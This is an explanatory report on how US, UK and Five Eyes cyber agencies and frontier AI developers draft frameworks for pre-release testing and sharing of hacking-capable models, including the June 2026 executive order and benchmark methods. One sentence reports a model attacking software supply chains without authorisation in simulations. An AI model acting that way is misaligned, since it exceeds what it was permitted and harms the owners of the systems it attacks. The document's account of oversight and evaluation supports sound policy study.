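# Cyber-defence frameworks written by national cyber agencies with AI developers: how they work and what voluntary commitments achieve

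## What cyber agencies and AI developers need from each other

A cyber-defence framework for frontier AI is a set of practices that a national cyber agency draws up with the companies that build the most capable AI models. It covers how those companies protect their systems, when officials may test a new model, and who fixes the software flaws it finds. The idea became more urgent in 2026, when AI models became able to break into software with little human help. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework of this kind.

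National cyber agencies are the government bodies that set or carry out a country's cyber defence. They work with frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build models at or near the highest level of capability. The agencies have had to rely mostly on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make and that are not legally binding in themselves. A binding rule, by contrast, is a duty that a law, regulation or official directive imposes, with a sanction for breach.

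### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a company sells a front-door lock with a badly cut part, and someone can open it by pushing in a thin strip of metal at the right angle. The badly cut part is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The strip of metal and the knowledge of how to use it together make up an exploit. When the company learns of the flaw, it sends out a replacement part, the patch, which protects only the houses where someone fits it. A locksmith skilled enough to find the flaw could warn the company or break into houses. Her skill is a dual-use capability, meaning it can be used for both defence and attack.

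Software flaws follow the same pattern, except that a single flaw can affect millions of machines. Anthropic defines a zero-day as a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. An N-day is a known flaw that many users have yet to patch.

### Who can give orders, and to whom

The US Office of the National Cyber Director is a policy office inside the Executive Office of the President. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1500. National Cyber Director*, the director advises the president, coordinates national cyber strategy, reviews other agencies' budget proposals and consults private-sector leaders on emerging technology. The same law does not change any other agency's authority. The director can tell a department that its budget does not fit the strategy but, as Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* points out, cannot force the department to change it.

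The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian cyber-defence agency, and it can give orders. It does so mainly through the binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* describes as "a compulsory direction to an agency". CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* lists a 2017 order to remove Kaspersky products and an August 2025 emergency order about a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued another directive, requiring federal agencies to repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and to put off the less dangerous ones. These directives do not bind hospitals, water companies or AI developers. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," a CISA official said, according to AFCEA, a defence-technology association. CISA "strongly encouraged"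 everyone else to follow the June directive.

CISA's directives also do not cover national security systems, the computers that handle military, intelligence and classified work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, is responsible for those. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, which replaced the earlier rules in 2026, makes the NSA's director the "National Manager" for these systems. The director may send an emergency directive to the head of any agency that runs one, and the directive can cover a system that a contractor operates for the agency. An interagency committee that includes the director sets the standing rules.

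Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is a technical authority within the signals-intelligence agency Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). It mainly gives advice and is not a regulator.

None of these US powers lets an agency make a frontier developer hand over a model or delay its release. Officials therefore need the developer's consent to examine a model before its release, and the US and the UK have both set up institutes that test models on a voluntary basis. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The UK's AI Security Institute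 (AISI) has measured the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it works with the NCSC, which publishes advice to businesses.

### The models of spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and released it only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

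The company's own tests explain the caution. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The researchers also ran their models against roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program's execution). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

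The researchers used a simple method to find new flaws. They placed a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it read, run and probe the code. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain bugs, and a final copy judged whether the reported bugs were real and worth attention. The method found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Two small mistakes in the code that handles acknowledgements of network traffic together let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

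Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model to write exploits. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching. A developer therefore cannot easily release the patching ability without the ability to write exploits, but it can control who uses the model. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the ability to build complete attack chains as a primary reason for the restricted release.

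In a separate test, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI found that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result is evidence only about small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

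OpenAI followed on 7 May with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking systems. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. With standard access, GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for a published flaw. For a user OpenAI had vetted, the same model wrote the exploit but would not use it against a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber did both. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so test results for GPT-5.5 are a fair guide to both. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview raised Anthropic's score to 6 of 10.

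Officials were as worried by the pace of change as by any single score. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the June 2026 order from an administration that had until then resisted measures it thought would slow AI.

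### What each side lacks

A frontier developer with such a model can find flaws far faster than anyone repairs them. When Anthropic published its results, the owners of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports by hand before sending them, to avoid flooding the volunteers and companies who maintain the code, but it could not make anyone install a patch. Developers also lack an intelligence service's knowledge of which hostile groups are active and what they want, and a cyber agency's standing contacts with the operators of power grids and hospitals. Deciding who deserves access is partly a job for government, and OpenAI drew on conversations with federal and state security officials when it designed its access levels.

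Agencies have threat intelligence and reach but lack the models. Using a model already on the market costs little. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long run through a simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. Developers have the computing power to train a frontier model and early knowledge of what the next one can do, which are harder to get. CAISI has evaluated models that remain unreleased, often with safeguards reduced or removed, because developers chose to supply them. Smaller countries also depend on developers' goodwill. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC NZ, describes working with providers to understand the risks and prepare its advice.

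Companies also control the machines on which much of the defence takes place. Hours before the Russian invasion of 2022, Microsoft detected destructive software aimed at Ukrainian networks, warned Kyiv and pushed out protection through its Defender service (Baldoni, 2026, *Fighting AI with AI*). A company that hosts an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) may be able to restrict or stop it when no government can. Baldoni's principle for such cases is that governments can mobilise private capabilities while authority and accountability stay public.

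Early access is most useful before attackers have access too, and that period is short. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The closed models in these comparisons predate Mythos Preview, and AISI cautions that the results do not predict how soon open models will match the spring 2026 jump in capability.

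### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies published a joint warning about frontier AI. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. CISA's acting director, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate and the heads of the four other countries' cyber centres, each of which is part of a signals-intelligence agency, signed the warning.

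They addressed boards and executives and recommended five measures:

- expose fewer systems to the internet;
- patch faster;
- deal with old products that no longer receive support;
- tighten control over who can log in to what;
- rehearse for a breach before it happens.

The agencies conceded that none of this was new, but argued that AI had made it urgent by shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They also called on vendors to act, but asked nothing specific of the companies that build the models.

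Models have advanced since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape*, a notice about CISA's directive of 10 June, lists Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as newly released and more capable. By September, AISI was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, it attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

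### From guidance to statute

The Five Eyes statement is guidance, the weakest instrument a government has, and an organisation can disregard it without breaking a promise or a law. A public pledge, such as the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is stronger because others can publicly hold a company to its word. Signed agreements such as CAISI's add detail about who will test what. In a purchase contract, a government can make security a condition of payment, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy counts procurement among the main ways the current US administration governs AI. Directives such as CISA's go further than contracts but bind only the agencies under them, while statutes can bind private companies and punish them for violations.

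The June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing of models. According to the summary on Mondaq, however, taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that declines risks damage to its reputation and closer national-security scrutiny.

A framework can do three things, whatever its legal strength. It can set security practice, as CISA's directives do for federal agencies and as OpenAI does by requiring users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing. It can arrange testing and access, deciding which officials see a model before release and which trusted partners (organisations that receive it early to strengthen their defences) get it next. And it can organise joint defence, so that when one party gives a warning, another can make the repair. US law already provides for a joint cyber planning office to organise such defence. Under the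 text on govinfo, the office has staff from the NSA, the FBI, the military's Cyber Command and other agencies, and supports private companies in carrying out shared plans. Baldoni wants governments to settle in advance what a company may do by itself in an emergency, such as cutting off an AI agent's access on systems the company controls, and when public authorities must take over.

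## How a joint framework gets written

Agencies and companies usually follow the same steps to write a joint framework. A president, minister or parliament gives an agency a mandate, and the agency chooses the participants, settles the scope and writes a draft. It may test the draft in an exercise before publishing it, and it later revises the text as technology changes. The choice of participants has varied most. In 2013, NIST opened its drafting to anyone who wished to comment, while in August 2026 the White House briefed selected companies on a text it kept from the public.

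### An open call: the NIST framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework began with an executive order that President Obama signed on 12 February 2013, after a cybersecurity bill had failed in the Senate. The order required an open public review and gave NIST 240 days to produce a preliminary framework for critical infrastructure and a year to finish it. NIST does not regulate anyone, so companies could describe their weaknesses to it with less fear of a penalty.

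Two weeks later NIST published a request for information, a notice inviting anyone to describe the standards they used and the gaps they saw. It received more than 200 responses. NIST then held five public workshops around the country, where engineers, executives and officials worked through the responses and successive outlines. It released the preliminary version in October 2013, took written comments for 45 days and published version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly one year after the order.

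The finished framework sorts security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under each function it lists outcomes, such as an up-to-date inventory of devices, with references to existing standards that explain how to achieve them. An organisation compares its current practice with a target it has chosen and plans how to close the gap. The framework treats a software developer much as it treats a bank, as an organisation with systems to protect, and includes little about products that other people might misuse.

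Companies got NIST to change the framework's text. The preliminary version had a detailed appendix on privacy, which many businesses opposed. NIST replaced it with a shorter passage that drew on an alternative submitted by an industry lawyer. Anyone could read the appendix, the objections and the replacement. NIST revised the framework in 2018 and again in 2024, when it added governance as a sixth function and widened its scope to organisations of every kind.

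### Invited contributors: the 2023 guidelines

The NCSC and CISA took a quicker and less open route for AI, inviting contributions instead of holding a public consultation. On 27 November 2023 they published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which 21 other agencies co-signed, bringing the number of countries backing it to 18. The document lists its contributors, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and research bodies such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. The agencies published only the final text, so readers cannot tell what each contributor changed or how long the work took.

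The guidelines are not binding and cover the design, development, deployment and operation of an AI system. They advise developers to work out how an attacker might abuse the system before building it, and to check the security of their suppliers. Developers should also protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, which a thief could copy. They should test the model's security before release, then monitor how the system behaves and have a plan ready for incidents.

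### A trial by exercise: the 2025 playbook

CISA wrote its instructions for handling attacks on AI systems through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a standing partnership with companies and other governments. It added the step of trying out the ideas in two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident and say what they would do at each stage. Such exercises reveal gaps with little effort, for instance when two organisations each assume that the other will warn customers.

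The first exercise, in June 2024, brought more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia. The second was that September at the San Francisco offices of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Participants in the second exercise worked through an AI incident in financial services and used the exercise to improve the draft. CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025.

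The playbook covers a narrower subject than the 2023 guidelines and gives more practical detail. A developer that discovers an attack on an AI system, or a vulnerability in one, can voluntarily report it to CISA, using the playbook's checklists to decide what to include. The checklists cover what happened, which systems and models the attack affected, what technical traces the attacker left and what the developer has done so far. The developer marks how widely CISA may share the information. The playbook also sets out what CISA will do in return, including checking the information and warning others at risk.

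### From a British code to a European standard

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology combined the two approaches to participation. It turned the NCSC's 2023 guidelines into a draft code of practice and asked for public views from May to August 2024. It received 123 responses, mostly favourable. The department published the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025, having added a thirteenth principle, on the safe disposal of data and models.

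The code is voluntary but is worded like a technical standard, in which "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to comply and "should" marks a recommendation. Under the code, for example, developers shall publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports and shall test a model before release. They must also treat a major update as a new version and test it again. This precision lets a customer or an auditor check whether a company has complied, which is difficult with the broader advice of 2023.

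The department planned from the start to take the code to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies, governments and research institutes. ETSI's committee on securing AI based a technical specification on the code and published it in April 2025. After national standards bodies voted, ETSI published a full European standard, EN 304 223, around the turn of the year. The process took about 20 months from public consultation to European standard. An ETSI standard does not bind companies by itself, but a buyer can write it into a contract, and a regulator can refer to it.

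### The American drafts of 2026

In February 2026 Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, announced that his office was writing an AI security policy framework with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework*, he wanted security built into American AI systems from the start and gave no completion date. The project mainly aimed to protect AI systems from attackers. Two months later, Mythos Preview turned the White House's attention to attacks that AI systems could carry out themselves.

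Officials first considered compulsory measures. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that members of the administration had considered a draft that required developers to give officials early access to new models. Some wanted to require a review before release as a condition of government contracts. By 20 May the draft described only a voluntary review. Mitchell's sources expected it to give Cairncross's office 60 days to write a framework, and said it would postpone deciding what to do if a review found a model dangerous.

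In late April, White House officials told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of these plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). On 19 May the Cyber Director's office briefed a wider group. According to The Information, it included OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI, as well as cloud providers, chip makers, cybersecurity firms and banks.

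President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of company leaders. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some of the executives were already flying in. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president and argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies in their race with China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between the evening of 20 May and the next morning.

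The industry and the administration were each divided. Semafor reports that OpenAI supported the order that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks helped to stop. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* draws on reporting by Politico to describe three camps in the administration. Sacks favoured innovation with few restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on the most capable models. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily.

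Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that their models were growing more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Trump approved a revised version on the night of 1 June. Aides finished the wording the next morning, and he signed it that day.

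### From 90 days to 30

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the May draft in full, and the signed order matches it almost word for word. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it, and the signed order reduced that period to 30 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR notes one other substantive difference. The signed order added the Commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult, where the draft had named only NIST's director.

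Sacks did the most to get the period shortened. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that he took his objection to the 90-day period directly to the president, and a source told Axios that he got it cut. WIRED's sources say that AI companies had also warned that 90 days was too burdensome, and BGR reports that some people in industry wanted only 14 days. Neither outlet names the companies.

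Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, with pushing for the clause that says the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. That clause and the voluntary framework were already in the May draft, so if the two men won those points, they did so before the cancellation. The industry's only substantive gain from the last-minute telephone calls was 60 days.

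Sacks said the shorter review period would let companies take part "without delaying new model releases". Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, accept that 90-day reviews would have put participants at a disadvantage, because they would have released their models later than companies that did not take part. They also doubt that CAISI had the staff for such long reviews, citing policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, officials could have had several models under review at once. The shorter period reduces this overlap but gives testers a third of the time for each model.

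### Who leads and who is consulted

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* makes the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) jointly responsible for the framework. They must design it "with AI developers" within 60 days and consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce secretary. The NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model after consulting the National Cyber Director and others.

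The Treasury's place at the head of the list surprised people in the industry. One told Axios that the department's expertise was unclear, since CISA and NIST had usually led work on serious vulnerabilities. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest the choice may reflect Bessent's large role in the White House response to Mythos. CSIS also points to a concern about protecting banks, but criticises the order for giving the Treasury the lead on the clearinghouse while only consulting offices with more technical knowledge. That criticism applies less to the access framework, because the NSA and CISA share the lead there.

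In practice, the Cyber Director's office did much of the work with companies. It briefed the industry in May. In July, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, it reportedly circulated the draft framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. The office's advisory role suits it to bringing the parties together, even when another body has formal responsibility.

What happened to the February project is less clear. Axios reported that the office was privately telling companies in May about AI security initiatives beyond the executive order, so the earlier work may have continued separately. At the Black Hat security conference on 4 August, Cairncross spoke about the administration's plans for securing AI. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) covers the executive order and his support for American open-source models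 but does not mention the framework he announced in February.

### A finished text that the public cannot read

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been ready on time and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the official would not say what the text contained or when companies would start using it.

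On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Either way, the White House had already called the text complete when the wider group saw it. In NIST's process, by contrast, companies of every size could comment on the preliminary version months before the final one.

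The administration then decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that allied governments, researchers and companies outside the process would have to guess how it worked. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework. The text was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September and when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October.

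Leaks have revealed part of the framework's scope. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework leaves out open models. A developer that was not briefed therefore has trouble telling whether the framework applies to its next model. Some in the industry told Semafor that such companies may decline to take part because they know too little about it.

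### Legal limits on drafting together

Competition law restricts what rival companies can agree among themselves. The Supreme Court recognised in 1961 that rivals in the United States may lobby the government jointly, so three developers can send officials a shared set of edits at little legal risk. The risk is greater if they agree, for example, to hold back new models for a month or to refuse early access to the same customer. An official's encouragement does not make such an agreement lawful. The June order reduces the problem by having each developer deal with the government about its own models.

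A 2015 US law gives some protection to companies that share information about threats, by limiting their liability and exempting them from competition law. Congress has repeatedly let the law lapse and then renewed it for short periods (Goodwin, 2026), so a framework that relies on it has an uncertain basis. In Europe, an open process offers some protection, because EU competition guidelines generally accept a technical standard if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent and companies remain free to ignore the result. ETSI's procedures follow this pattern.

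A second American law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, applies when an agency sets up or uses a group of outsiders for collective advice. The group needs a charter and a balanced membership, and must normally meet in public. Agencies can stay outside the act by asking people for their individual views or, as NIST did, by letting anyone attend. The Department of Homeland Security once had an exempt council in which officials and infrastructure companies could talk in private, but closed it in March 2025. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in 1989, when it held that the Justice Department could consult a bar association's committee about judges without following the act's rules. Officials can probably accept joint edits from three companies under that reading, and the act does little to open this kind of drafting to others.

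The June order also classifies the process for measuring a model's cyber abilities, and officials share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Publishing a detailed test of what a model can attack might help an attacker, but secrecy means that few people outside government can judge whether the threshold is sensible. The order does not classify the framework itself. The White House official who spoke to Axios did not claim it was secret, and said only that the administration had no duty to broadcast everything unclassified.

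### Whether companies write their own terms

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. A joint drafting process is vulnerable to it because the companies know more than the officials and have more at stake than most members of the public. Smaller developers and those that release open models told Nolan that the framework could entrench the largest companies, and that customers might come to regard those companies' closed models as approved by the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

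The drafting history gives these worries some support. Three of the strongest developers edited the text before their competitors saw it, and pressure from within the industry shortened the review. CSIS concludes that leading technology executives can delay or approve White House policy. But the companies wanted different things, and excluding open models could help the leaders' rivals as well as harm them. Nolan reports that some observers expect companies trying to catch up to benefit from fewer obstacles.

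Others think the government has too much power over the companies. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the controls were a warning to other developers to cooperate, and that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticises the administration, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, also described the framework as licensing in disguise. Both fears could be justified, because large companies may help write terms that officials then apply as they please. Outsiders cannot tell how much the three developers obtained without seeing the draft, the edits and the final text.

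The administration replies that outsiders cannot write workable controls alone. Cairncross told the Black Hat audience that government should not write rules in a vacuum, and that a fixed set of regulations would be obsolete within 48 hours. A White House spokeswoman told Mitchell that the work would be impossible without the expertise of industry leaders. This argument has considerable merit, because developers know what their next model is likely to do, how they store its weights and which of their staff can reach them. An official without that knowledge could easily demand a precaution that slows testing and protects nothing. Industry knowledge also matters in the dispute over 90 days, since a sensible review period depends on how often companies release models and how long the tests take.

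Outsiders also notice things that participants miss or prefer not to raise. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked Insurance Journal what the government would do with a model received 30 days early. He pointed out that access to a model does not by itself give anyone something to fix, as a report of a software flaw does for the vendor. The need for expertise is a strong reason to include developers in the drafting, but a much weaker reason to keep the finished text from everyone else. Britain's code drew on guidelines that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had helped to write, and the government still published the draft for public comment.

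## How models are tested and shared before release

The August 2026 framework is unpublished, but its drafters' instructions are public. Section 3 of the June 2026 order sets up a classified test of hacking ability and lets developers give the government early access to models that pass a threshold.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Clause (a) of the White House order requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers score different models in the same way. Officials must also decide how well a model has to perform to count as a covered frontier model. The definition considers only cyber ability, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but gave dangerous help with biology. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for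 Frontier Models*, a law firm's commentary, interprets "maintain" to mean that officials will adjust the process as models improve.

The NSA's director makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but need not follow their advice. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. Both Cooley and Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) interpret the wording to include the decision on each model. Officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its own model scored.

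A developer cannot opt out of this part, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA applies the label through a test the developer can neither see nor contest. He is right about the label, but the NSA cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer supplies it. The label also creates no duty under the order. A developer that withholds its model until launch can expect the NSA to test it afterwards, when anyone can use it.

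Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), developers can ask whether a model still under development counts as a covered model. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access steals or leaks the model). They can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

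Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This stops officials from citing section 3 to require licences, but it is not the explicit prohibition on licensing that Defense One describes. Section 5 of the order leaves agencies whatever authority they have under other laws, including the export-control law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. Just Security argues that the order could not have created a licensing system anyway, because that would have required an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not rely on the order to sue if officials kept a model for 40 days.

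### When the 30 days run

Developers give the government access "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", so the 30 days run before the partners receive the model. Public release can follow weeks or months later. Many reports instead count the 30 days back from public release. Forlini wrote that developers have up to 30 days to submit models before public release, and SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) also uses the public launch. Axios described the earlier 90-day draft the same way in May. CAISI's agreements may add to the confusion, because they do provide for testing before public release.

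For example, the developer of a hypothetical model called Heron plans to release it to the public on 1 June 2027 and wants defenders to have it about six weeks earlier.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the order provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer tells officials about Heron and asks whether it is a covered frontier model | The developer may ask; no deadline for an answer |
| 15 March | After tests, the NSA's director decides that it is | The director decides after consulting others |
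| 22 March | The government's access begins | Up to 30 days, under agreed protections |
| 14 April | The developer and officials settle the list of trusted partners | They choose together; no deadline |
| 21 April | The 30 days end, and a bank, a power company and the maker of an operating system receive Heron | The planned partner release ends the 30 days |
| 1 June | The developer releases Heron to the public | No date or minimum wait |

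Under the order's wording, officials have Heron 71 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, officials would first receive it on 2 May, 11 days after the bank and the power company. That would be too late to use test results to help choose the partners, or to warn the developer of a problem before it shared the model.

The order limits only one stage of this process. It also sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer could offer officials a week and still comply. It is written as if every covered model goes to partners first, and it gives no starting point for one that goes straight to the public.

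OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out before the framework was ready, followed a looser process. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, at their request, it opened a limited preview to a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release, which followed the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

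### Measuring a model's ability to hack

The American benchmark is secret, but AISI publishes results from its own tests, which give some idea of what such a benchmark could contain. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from security training. A tester hides a short string of text, the flag, inside a program or machine with a deliberate weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to read the flag. A computer can check the answer immediately, so testers can easily run many tasks and compare models.

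AISI has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites and breaking badly designed encryption. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks, so the three-point gap between the top two is weak evidence of which is the better hacker. The gap of roughly 20 points between them and the older models is much stronger evidence of a difference in skill. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that, according to AISI, the best models could barely finish beginners' tasks two years earlier.

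Unlike real software, a capture-the-flag task has a known answer and makes clear that there is something to find. For a more realistic test, testers can give a model the code of a widely used program and ask it to look for unknown flaws, as Anthropic did when Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. This is closer to what defenders and attackers do, but it is harder to score. A specialist has to confirm each report, and testers cannot calculate what share of the flaws the model missed because nobody knows how many the program contains. Testers can get a firmer score by using flaws that are already public, but the answers may have been in the model's training data.

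The most demanding tests measure whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where each successful step makes the next one possible. Its 32-step corporate network, "The Last Ones", has four sub-networks and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

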